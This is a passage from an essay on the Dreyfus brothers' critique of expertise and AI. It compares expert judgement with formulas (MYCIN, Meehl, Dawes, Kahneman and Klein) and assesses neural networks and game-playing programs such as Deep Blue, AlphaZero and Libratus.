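### The MYCIN trial

The strongest evidence against the brothers came from MYCIN, the program that advised on antibiotics. An earlier trial was hard to interpret, partly because the specialists rating the advice knew which of it came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed this problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records and wrote a summary of each. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, two less senior physicians and a medical student each recommended treatment based on the summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the recommendations without knowing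 who had made them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

The specialists who judged the recommendations found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. In every case where a drug existed that would have worked against the actual infection, MYCIN recommended one, as did three of the five Stanford specialists. The best specialist was only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the trial does not show that MYCIN was better than that specialist. But MYCIN did as well as the specialists, so it is hard to call it merely competent.

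Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases were very few. Their raters also disagreed. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four found that unacceptable. A program that follows the consensus may get high ratings from such a panel even if an unconventional specialist's patients do better.

The brothers did not discuss the trial in *Mindless Machines*. They mentioned MYCIN as a program that interprets blood tests, and said that every expert system had failed to outperform its human counterparts. In their later draft on Socrates and expert systems, they called the performance of such programs impressive "in their narrow areas", but still denied that the programs could rival experts.

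A better reply would have been that the Stanford specialists never saw the patients. Somebody else had examined them and decided what to write down, and experience should matter most in that part of the work. On this view, the trial compared MYCIN with experts who had lost their main advantage. But Internist-I and the case discussants also worked from findings that other people had collected, so the brothers could not dismiss the MYCIN trial for that reason and keep their own best figures. If they restricted their claim to cases where nobody has prepared the facts, they would have to drop the general statement that programs built from experts' rules never equal experts.

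### What designers made of the division

Stuart and MYCIN's designers agreed about who needed help. Yu and colleagues thought the program would be most valuable to physicians with limited experience of a particular infection. Stuart and the designers disagreed about whether its users had to choose between an explanation and expert advice. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* recounts that the designers, Shortliffe and Buchanan, thought users would accept MYCIN only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice. The 1979 trial rated only the advice, so it is no evidence that the explanations were good. But the program that did so well in the trial could also justify a recommendation when a physician asked. An experienced physician who disagrees with MYCIN can look at the rules it used and see where they went wrong. The explanation will not mention a fact that no rule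 covers, though, so she has to notice the fact herself.

The designers of Internist-I had always relied on the user to choose which findings to enter. Pople (1982), in *Internist-I transcript*, notes that a session began with this choice. Internist-I's successor, QMR, gave physicians more control by letting them use its medical knowledge as a reference work and rearrange the information to suit their questions, instead of waiting for a diagnosis.

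Hubert Dreyfus and Weizenbaum had a more direct influence on a group of mainly European researchers who wanted to build technology around people's skills. Both men were founding advisers of the group's journal, *AI & Society*. In an editorial in their memory, *From judgment to calculation*, Gill (2019) describes Weizenbaum's worry about the move from judgement to calculation as one of the journal's driving forces. Gill wants skilled practitioners to be able to intervene at every stage between collecting data and acting on it. This goes further than Stuart's proposal, which gave whole problems either to the expert or to the model.

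Not everybody in the group accepted the brothers' account of experts. Gill reports that Massimo Negrotti, like Feigenbaum, thought experts might still be applying rules without being aware of it. Negrotti argued that an expert's personal rules would have to be broadly consistent with the ones she had learned, or her decisions would fail. Designers can leave this dispute open, because the factory manager cannot state her hunch in a form a modeller could use, whether it comes from fast rules or from no rules.

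Some designers of business software accepted much of Stuart's description of experts but rejected his advice to them. They wanted managers to move back and forth between intuition and analysis, using hunches and models to check each other. Their systems would let a manager change a result that seemed wrong to her, warn her if she was deciding too quickly, and record her decisions and how they turned out. Stuart had relied on the manager's self-assurance, but after enough decisions this record could help the company check whether her confidence was justified, by comparing the results when she overruled the model with the results when she followed it.

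## Do experts judge better than formulas?

Stuart Dreyfus advised experts never to accept a model's conclusion against their own intuition. Psychologists had by then been comparing professionals with simple formulas for more than forty years, and in most comparisons the formula did at least as well, sometimes using only two facts about a person whom the professional had interviewed. This is the most serious evidence against his advice, though it applies to some kinds of expert much more than others.

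### Counsellors and clerks

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He was interested in how people combine information once they have it. Grove and Meehl later described the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks the information over informally, perhaps discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone applies a fixed procedure to it, such as a statistical prediction rule.

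Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a study by Sarbin, in which a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. The clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation derived from earlier students. Experienced counsellors had the same two numbers, further test results, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Sarbin reported two pairs of correlations between forecasts and grades, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The clerk's were 0.45 and 0.70, and the counsellors' were 0.35 and 0.69. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the extra information had not made the counsellors' forecasts more accurate than the clerk's.

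Another study, by Burgess, covered 1,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime and the length of his sentence, and counted how many were in his favour. When this method predicted success on parole, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, which presumably spared them some of the hardest ones.

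Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict one was, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He was cautious in his conclusions because nearly all the studies dealt with predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and he often knew little about how good the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested their formula on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is.

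Later reviews found much the same on a larger scale. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods did better in 63 of the studies and clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. Mechanical methods had a large advantage in forecasting college performance, job turnover and suicide attempts, and in diagnosing throat infections. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods only "somewhat" more accurate.

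Saying that formulas beat experts is therefore an exaggeration, since in nearly half of the 136 studies reviewed by Grove and colleagues they only equalled them. But a tie is still awkward for the Dreyfus brothers, who held that a rule-based system could never rival an expert. It is also a good practical reason to use the formula, because the formula costs almost nothing. The review left out non-human outcomes such as horse races, so it cannot settle Hubert Dreyfus's argument about the bettor.

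Experts who rely on their senses have also lost some of these contests. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout describe a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters did, and accounted for 83% of the variation in price. The price of a wine is not the same as its quality, but predicting prices is a fair test for tasters who tell clients which bottles will rise in value.

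### Why crude formulas work

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, explained why a method as simple as Burgess's counting of facts can compete with a psychiatrist. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) called a formula "proper" if a statistician has chosen the weight of each factor to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. An "improper" formula gets its weights some other way, for instance by making them all equal. One of his examples predicted how happy couples were by subtracting their rate of arguing from their rate of lovemaking. Of 30 couples who reported a happy marriage, only two argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

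Dawes's main example came from his own department. In 1969 the staff rated 111 graduate students who had arrived a few years earlier. Dawes tried to predict the ratings from three facts in each student's application: test scores, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college had been. A formula with fitted weights correlated 0.38 with the ratings of students he had not used to fit them. Equal weights did better, at 0.48, because a sample of this size is too small to fix the best weights reliably. The admissions committee's scores correlated only 0.19 with the ratings.

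That last figure needs some caution. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students because the committee had changed its scale from year to year. The committee had also admitted all of these students. If it had rightly rejected the weakest applicants, the figure doesn't reflect that, and its scores for the students it admitted may have been too close together to predict much.

But Dawes and his colleague Corrigan found the same pattern elsewhere. They used statistics to work out how each judge weighted the facts on average, then applied those weights mechanically to the same cases. They also tried thousands of formulas with random weights, requiring only that each factor counted in the right direction. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

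| What people had to predict | The judges | A formula copying each judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The ratings of Oregon's graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

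The formulas that copied the judges were more accurate than the judges. They contained only the judges' own average policy, so the judges must have lost accuracy by applying it inconsistently.

For example, suppose a department has one place left and two applicants, Ann and Ben. It measures each fact by how far the applicant is above or below average, in comparable units. The judge thinks all three facts matter about equally. But on Monday, after reading about the value of tests, she counts them double. On Tuesday she hears that a student with brilliant test scores has dropped out, and she counts grades double instead.

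| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +1.5 | 0 |
| Grades | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| College | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Judge's total on Monday | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge's total on Tuesday | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Neither of her weightings is foolish, but who gets the place depends on which day she reads each file. If she reads Ben's on Monday and Ann's on Tuesday, they tie.

A simple calculation shows how much such wavering reduces accuracy. Suppose that the equal-weights total correlates 0.48 with later success, as at Oregon, and that a judge's scores are that total plus random noise with the same variance. Her scores will correlate 0.48/√2, or about 0.34, with success, even though her policy is sound. If four such judges score each file independently and their scores are averaged, some of the noise cancels and the correlation rises to about 0.43. So Stuart's advice to consult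 other experts is good even if none of them sees anything new.

At Oregon, a formula that applied the committee's own weights with perfect consistency reached only 0.25, less than random weights did, so the committee had weighed the facts badly as well as inconsistently.

These results weaken one of Stuart's best arguments against models, that experts do not really add up weighted considerations and will invent weights if asked for them. He may be right about experts, but Dawes found that the exact weights seldom matter much. If two factors are unrelated, a total that counts the first double correlates 0.80 with a total that counts the second double. A modeller who gets the factors and their directions right can therefore use approximate weights. This works only if more of each factor is always better, or always worse, whatever the other factors are. The jockey's quarrel with the owner was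 a problem for Dreyfus's betting program because it could count either way.

### What the experts were good at

Someone still had to know to count arguments and lovemaking. Dawes thought that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and recognising the relevant facts than at combining them. He cited de Groot's finding that chess grandmasters consider no more moves than weaker players but know which ones to look at.

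His best evidence was a 1972 study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded features of it, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings were useless for predicting how long patients would live, but Einhorn's formula, which used the features the same doctors had recorded, did predict survival. Meehl had described a similar case, in which skilled readers of interview records could reliably rate fairly complex features of a client. A crude formula combining their ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47, while the readers' own overall forecasts were no better than guessing.

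Einhorn's doctors were expert at assessing the elements but poor at assessing the whole, which is almost the reverse of what the Dreyfus brothers expected. In their paper on Socrates and expert systems, they wrote that "In evaluating elements, experts have no expertise", because with experience they respond to whole situations. Hubert could still point out that seeing a feature in a biopsy takes a trained eye, and that a clerk with an equation could not have done it. In the terms used here, the doctors used judgement to describe the slide, but they would have done better to leave the conclusion to the formula's calculation.

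Hammond and Adelman, whose wish for inspectable decisions Stuart had rejected, applied this division of labour to a public dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, which they said was more likely to stop an attacker from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it caused far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts who supported them. According to Dawes, Hammond and Adelman asked the policy-makers what a bullet should do, and got three answers: stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harming bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point, but not to say which one the police should use.

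The ratings showed that a bullet's stopping power depended mostly on how wide a wound it made, and the danger to life and to bystanders on how deep it went. A bullet could therefore have high stopping power without being more dangerous. The policy-makers could not agree on how to weight these factors, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet that scored highest had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people seriously, and the city council accepted it.

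Stuart had said that the public must choose between a transparent novice and a mysterious expert. In Denver, the experts could rate the bullets intuitively, while everybody could inspect how the ratings led to a decision. The process produced agreement, but nobody checked the choice against what happened when officers fired the bullets. The equal weights were also a moral decision, since they put stopping an attacker and sparing his life on one scale. In Weizenbaum's terms, the arithmetic decided, but the city council had to choose to accept that scale.

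### Were the tests fair?

Stuart Dreyfus knew of research that made experts look bad, and in his 1981 report he gave several reasons for distrusting it. Many of the experiments used artificial tasks, such as estimating probabilities from coin tosses or from poker chips drawn out of a bag, where a formula from probability theory is correct by construction. Real experience teaches people to look for patterns in events that affect one another, so Stuart suggested that someone who sees patterns in coin tosses may be misapplying a useful skill.

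This complaint is reasonable for coin tosses, but it does not apply to the studies Meehl collected. The Minnesota counsellors were predicting the grades of real students they had just met. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office who dealt with new students predicted the grades of 100 of them. They had letters of recommendation and the students' own statements as well as the two numbers in the formula, but only one of them predicted more accurately than the formula.

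He also objected that researchers asked experts for forecasts they do not normally make. Security analysts think about how a share will behave, but one experiment asked them for exact probabilities about its price in 14 days, which nobody asks them for at work. Other experts, such as contractors estimating costs, have reasons not to be accurate. Stuart thought weather forecasters were the fairest test, because they forecast every day and have no motive to skew their forecasts. He reported that they did not show the usual biases.

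Libby's 1976 study of bank lending comes closer to what experts normally do. He asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 firms in a group of 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers chose the five financial ratios they wanted to see. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Dawes pointed out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and that only nine of the officers did better than that. The test was still somewhat artificial, since the officers never met the borrowers and the share of firms that went bankrupt was much higher than among a bank's usual customers.

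Stuart's remaining objection was that real situations cannot be repeated. A manager who expands a factory and loses money may have made a good decision and been unlucky. This is true of any single case, but it matters much less when an expert makes many similar decisions. Although no prisoner's release can be repeated, Burgess could count what happened to a thousand prisoners. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with a similar example, the parole board in Pennsylvania, which considers every offender with a maximum sentence of two years or more once half of that sentence is over.

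The objection does apply to the factory manager with her three expansions, but it also gives a reason to doubt her expertise. If three outcomes are too few for researchers to tell whether she is an expert, they are also too few for her to have learned much from them.

Defenders of experts often say that the researchers picked the wrong ones. The Dreyfus brothers' claims were about the best people in a field, whose performance could be hidden by an average. Dawes checked for such people where he could. Of the 29 clinical psychologists who tried to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients, five did better than equal weights and none did better than the proper formula. Meehl had warned that even the best clinician in a study might be only "the momentarily luckiest fellow" in a group of equally mediocre guessers. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out. Until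 they do, defenders can still suppose that better experts exist, but Dawes was right to ask who they are.

### When intuition earns trust

Fire commanders, unlike clinical psychologists, often seem to know exactly what to do. Gary Klein, who made his name studying them, found that under pressure they usually thought of only one course of action, though he had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they could not make it work. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing that people's intuitions mislead them, but when he and Klein worked for several years to establish where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed.

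Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that skilled intuition can develop only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to provide cues to what is going on or what will happen next, even if nobody can say what those cues are. People also need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn the cues. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out if he has misread them. By contrast, public information is unlikely to show how a particular share will do, because traders would already have acted on it and changed the price.

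An environment can be regular enough to learn from even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but they can learn to play well because good play wins over time. Long experience is not enough, however. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Tetlock (2005), who collected long-term political forecasts from highly educated specialists and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Feedback can even teach people the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician was admired for sensing which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he was infecting them because he did not wash his hands.

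These conditions explain most of the apparent conflict in the evidence. The Dreyfus brothers built their model on drivers, chess players and pilots, who find out within seconds or hours how well they did. Meehl's clinicians were predicting what a person would do months later, from weak cues, and often never learned the result. Kahneman and Klein think formulas do best in such settings because a formula uses a weak cue the same way every time. They also expect formulas to outperform people where the right answer is nearly always obvious and people fail only because their attention wanders.

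The conditions also explain why Stuart's favourite weather forecasters did well. They find out every day whether they were right. But they are less successful with hail than with temperature and rain. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal for a professional to have real skill at some parts of the job and none at others. They also doubt that people can reliably tell by feel which parts they are skilled at.

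Kahneman had learned this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure after the next interview. He and Klein concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on whether the evidence makes a consistent story, even if that evidence is flimsy. Stuart had told managers to use their confidence to decide whether to trust their own judgment over a model. On this evidence, that is bad advice, at least for managers who seldom find out how their decisions turned out.

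The Dreyfus brothers are more nearly right about people like the nurses Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied in 1993 on a ward for newborn babies. These nurses, who were much like Benner's, could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, and at first could not say how. But by asking about particular incidents in detail, the researchers worked out many of the cues, including some that had not appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Crandall and another colleague, Gamblian, confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and used them to create a training programme for new nurses.

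The Dreyfus brothers had said that experts who are asked for their rules can only recite the rules they learned as beginners. But no beginner had learned these cues, because nobody had written them down. The list may not include everything an experienced nurse sees, and it took skilled interviewers to obtain it. Still, it makes it hard to accept that putting expertise into words always reduces it to what a novice knows.

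### The ballistics expert

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought that juries should respect a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and is certain that one came from a particular gun. They regretted that a jury would assess the expert's argument instead of "his past record and good judgment". This is a better standard than they may have realised, because a court can ask for an expert's record.

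The first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions may well hold here, since the marks gun barrels leave may be regular enough for somebody to learn. Feedback is the difficulty, because an examiner who declares a match in a criminal case does not normally find out whether he was right, however many bullets he has seen. He may hear that the jury convicted, but his own testimony helped to bring that about, so he is in something like the position of the physician with unwashed hands.

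The examiner could get proper feedback from test bullets if the person who fired them recorded which gun each came from. The same kind of test would give the jury an error rate without requiring him to explain anything. To be informative, it would have to include bullets from very similar guns and report how often he declined to answer. A record is much harder to interpret when people can set doubtful cases aside, as with Burgess's psychiatrists.

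Even a low error rate might not justify certainty. Suppose the examiner always recognises the right gun, but wrongly declares a match for one in every hundred other guns. If the police already have strong evidence against a suspect and test only his gun, a match greatly strengthens the case against him. If they test 200 guns from the neighbourhood, including the right one, they should expect about two false matches as well as the true one, and the examiner may feel equally sure about all three. Examining the bullet more closely would not help him tell the jury which of these situations it is in.

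The Dreyfus brothers were right that a fluent explanation is no proof of skill. A witness may have learned to talk persuasively about scratches without getting any better at matching them. But the remedy is to test him, and until someone does, the jury can't distinguish him from an equally confident witness who is usually wrong. The brothers thought it ironic that judges demand reasons from experts but rarely explain their own choice of precedents. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that put court judges among the professions whose experienced members perform poorly, so perhaps judges should explain their choices more often too.

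### Letting people overrule the formula

Few organisations let a formula make the whole decision. In the 1970s Dawes knew of four American universities that used a formula to select students, and all four used it only to draw up a shortlist. The hope is that a person who sees the formula's result and can overrule it will do better than the person or the formula alone.

Meehl reported an early test of this by Melton. Fourteen counsellors, all graduate students in psychology, tried to predict the grades of 543 new university students after interviews of up to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-factor equation, and the other three were not clearly better. When counsellors saw the equation's forecast first, they still tended to do worse than the equation, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. But seeing the forecast helped the weakest counsellors enough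 that they caught up with the best.

This is consistent with Stuart's view that models are useful to inexperienced people, and it shows how a person can make a good forecast worse while trying to improve it. It does not test his view of experts, because Melton's counsellors were still students.

An expert who reverses some of a formula's answers to yes-or-no questions improves the results only if more than half of the answers she reverses were wrong. Suppose the formula is right in 80 cases out of 100, and she reverses ten of its answers. If four of those ten were wrong, she corrects four mistakes and introduces six, and the number of correct answers falls to 78. Since the formula is wrong in only a fifth of cases, she has to be very good at finding its mistakes, and being right as often as the formula would not be enough.

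People are bad at comparing the mistakes of experts and formulas. Dawes saw a hospital in Ann Arbor give up a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though it had done better than any clinician tested. People remember a diagnosis that any trained person can see is absurd, but they miss clinicians' less spectacular mistakes because nobody lists them. Dawes suggested that clinicians write down their predictions and check them later.

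Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise any formula that replaces human judgement, because conditions change and a formula that used to work may stop working. But they cite evidence that people become passive and less alert when an automatic system is in charge. An expert who checks a formula's results may therefore fail to notice when it stops working, and may also interfere when it is right.

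Their account of expertise suggests when a physician should overrule the formula. People are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound, but real experts can be good at noticing that a case does not fit any familiar pattern. A physician who suspects that a nurse has mislabelled a sample has noticed something the formula does not include. She has a much better reason to set its result aside than a colleague who has only the facts the formula uses and feels sure of a different answer. She may not be able to state a rule for what counts as odd, and Dreyfus would have said that nobody could. But she can say what caught her attention, and the hospital can test the sample again.

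## Do neural networks and language models escape the argument?

A neural network can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. A hospital whose best nurses cannot say how they recognise an infection could train a network on thousands of babies' records, each marked with whether the baby turned out to be infected. The regress argument, that applying a rule takes either judgement or another rule, was about programs whose rules people had written. The Dreyfus brothers also had reason to take networks seriously, because they had described expertise as the ability to tell thousands of situations apart without rules. They now had to ask whether a network would learn the same things from its examples as a person would.

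### Learning without a theory

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, trace the neural network approach to Frank Rosenblatt, who built a simple network called the perceptron in the 1950s. Rosenblatt thought it would be very hard to specify intelligent behaviour in advance, and easier to build a device that could learn it. But in 1969 Seymour Papert, who had already written his reply to Dreyfus, and Marvin Minsky published a book on what perceptrons could not do.

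One of their examples was telling whether an odd number of points is lit. The proof is short for two points. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a lit point and 0 for a dark one, and suppose the network outputs "odd" whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. It must not output "odd" when both points are dark, so t cannot be negative. It must output "odd" when either point alone is lit, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Their sum is then also greater than t, so the network wrongly outputs "odd" when both are lit.

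The remedy is a hidden node, which sits between the input and the output. If a hidden node h switches on only when both points are lit, then x₁ + x₂ − 2h equals 1 when exactly one point is lit and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with hidden layers, but most researchers took the book as a reason to give up on networks altogether. The brothers blamed this partly on the philosophical prejudice that understanding anything means having a theory of it. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers began training networks with hidden nodes by back propagation. This procedure works backwards from the error in the output to find how each connection affects it, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error.

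The brothers hoped that such networks would show that people, too, behave intelligently without a theory of the world. A sceptic could reply that a trained network does contain a theory, which nobody has extracted yet. The brothers discussed a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its nodes roughly matched features people use, such as generation and nationality, but most had no recognisable meaning. One could still list the inputs that activate a node and invent a name for what they have in common. The brothers pointed out that training the network on one more example might change the list, so the invented features would not be a stable theory of families. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a network trained on a geologist's decisions to contain the geologist's rules.

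### Which cases count as the same?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote that the neural network approach "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". Their main doubt was whether networks could generalise, that is, respond correctly to cases that were not among the examples they were trained on.

Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8, most people say 16, because each number is double the last. But 14 also fits, because the gaps could be 2, 4 and 6. A network that answers 14 has still generalised, using a different pattern that fits everything it was given, and the examples alone cannot show that this pattern is wrong. People usually agree on the answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. Designers can make a network give the same answer by building it to learn only certain kinds of pattern, but it then relies on the designers' sense of what is reasonable, which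 may be wrong in a different context.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus suggested that a network might need the size and structure of a human brain to generalise as people do. They thought that to learn from its own experience rather than from a trainer's corrections, it would also require human needs and emotions and a body that can be hurt.

They were right to worry about generalisation. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published a study of networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that had supplied the training images. Zech's group also found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in another's, so a network could score well partly by recognising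 the hospital system. A radiologist would know that the way a hospital takes X-rays is not evidence about a patient's lungs.

It is much less clear that a body would fix the problem. Zech's networks might have done better with images from many more hospitals. People's needs and bodies may explain why they find some generalisations reasonable, but a network might learn the same preferences from a very large record of what people have said and done. The brothers did not consider this, and in 1988 nobody had a record or a computer large enough to try it.

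### Would a machine need a body like ours?

Hubert Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, assessed several researchers' attempts to build machines on ideas close to his own. He judged them by whether they could deal with the frame problem. When something changes, a program has to find out which of its stored facts are out of date, and it cannot check them all. Minsky had proposed grouping facts into "frames" for typical situations, such as a child's birthday party. Dreyfus objected that the program would need another frame to recognise that it was at a party, and then another to select that one.

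Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, avoided the problem by building robots that relied on their sensors instead of keeping a description of the world that could go out of date. Dreyfus thought this an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do, and learned nothing. He made a similar complaint about Pengi, Agre and Chapman's game-playing program. Its programmers had decided in advance what could matter in the game, and a rule dictated each response.

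He had more hope for the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied how rabbits recognise smells. In Freeman's model, brain activity settles into one of several stable patterns, as a marble rolls into a hollow in an uneven surface. Experience shapes the surface, and learning that a new smell matters reshapes all of it instead of adding one entry to a list. Dreyfus thought that a brain like this would not have to search for what was relevant. A teacher who knows her classroom opens a window when the room gets warm, and ignores the chalk marks on the desks but not those on the blackboard. Her past experience has changed how the room looks to her, so she does not need to check a list of facts.

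Dreyfus conceded a good deal here. Freeman had programmed his model on a digital computer, the kind of machine that Dreyfus had ruled out for such work in 1965. The horse race, where almost any fact might matter, also no longer seemed a mystery to Dreyfus. His remaining objection was that things matter to people because of their needs, bodies and culture. He thought a program that learned to act intelligently in the human world would need a detailed model of all these, including pleasures and pains, and that nobody had any chance of writing one.

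This objection is easier to test than the regress argument because it predicts that a program without anything like a human body will be bad at picking out what matters to people. Dreyfus made this prediction more than a decade before large language models became widely available.

### Checkers, chess and poker

The brothers' predictions about games are older and more definite. In *Mindless Machines*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts." Their main example was Samuel's checkers program, which used rules of thumb from master players. It learned to beat Samuel but could not beat the masters.

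Their other example was chess. In 1968 David Levy, a British international master, bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet, and in 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, four games to none. Levy concluded that programmers might get further if they studied how human masters think.

Programs have since beaten the best players at both games, and at poker.

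| Program | Result | Where its skill came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chinook (checkers) | Took the world man-machine title in 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness after six draws | Search, hand-written scoring rules and a store of solved endings |
| Deep Blue (chess) | Beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, 3½–2½ in 1997 | Search of about 200 million positions a second, with scoring rules that grandmasters helped to refine |
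| AlphaZero (chess) | Won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 against Stockfish, a leading chess program, in results published in 2018 | A neural network trained on games against itself, with search |
| Libratus (two-player poker) | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017 | A strategy calculated through play against itself |
| Pluribus (six-player poker) | Beat groups of five professionals over 10,000 hands in 2019 | The same general method |

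Deep Blue comes closest to refuting the brothers' sentence as they wrote it. The program used knowledge from grandmasters such as Joel Benjamin, who worked on it, and it played better than they did. In 1984 the brothers had credited the computer with "incredible speed" and still said it would stay below the experts, which weakens the reply that Deep Blue won through speed and not through the grandmasters' rules. Levy's advice also turned out badly, since Deep Blue's engineers succeeded with more of the searching he had advised against.

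This defeat does not refute the brothers' description of how people play. Kasparov did not examine 200 million positions a second, yet he nearly matched a machine that did. That is hard to explain unless strong players find good moves mainly by something other than search, as both the Dreyfus brothers and Simon believed.

AlphaZero, from the London company DeepMind, is more interesting because its neural network does something like the brothers' "zeroing in". Given a position, the network immediately estimates who will win and how promising each move is, and a search then concentrates on the promising moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. It started with only the rules of chess and random play. Because it used no rules extracted from experts, it does not contradict the brothers' sentence, but it does contradict their broader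 claim in the same article that most expertise depends on "unique human qualities" that no machine can ever mimic, at least if mimicking means doing the job as well.

DeepMind rated the related program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 in Go when it could search, and at 3,055 when it had to play whatever move its network ranked highest. The lower rating is close to the one DeepMind gave the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. A trained network can therefore reach professional strength without searching, and searching makes it far stronger. Neither result proves anything about human brains, but the first fits the brothers' account of intuition, and the second fits Gobet's objection that they underrated calculation.

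Stuart Dreyfus had already set chess aside as a special case and was more interested in poker. In his 1981 report, he called poker an "unstructured repeatable game" and said it would be "of interest" to compare professional gamblers with formal models. He did not call this a decisive test, but he proposed the comparison thirty-six years before anyone had the result.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University wrote both of the poker programs in the table. Their method starts with random play. After each practice hand, the program calculates how much better it would have done with each of the other actions. Suppose it folded and lost 10 chips, when calling would have won 40 and raising would have lost 30. Calling would have been 50 chips better, and this difference is called the program's "regret" for not calling. It has no regret for not raising, which would have lost more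 than folding. The program adds up these regrets over many hands and chooses each action in proportion to its total. In two-player poker, the average of all these strategies gets closer to one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) a hand. That came to about $1.77 million in play money, far more than luck could plausibly explain. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. It won 0.048 big blinds a hand with a standard error of 0.025, so a program no better than its opponents would have had roughly a 3% chance of doing at least as well.

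Formal models therefore won the comparison that Stuart had suggested. Poker's rules fix the possible actions and what each player stands to win, so a defender might say that the game was never really unstructured, but this was just as true in 1981. Poker's psychology had attracted Stuart, and good human players may well size up their opponents as he thought. The programs won without doing this, because a strategy that nobody can exploit does not depend on what sort of person the opponent is.

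### Reckoning and judgement

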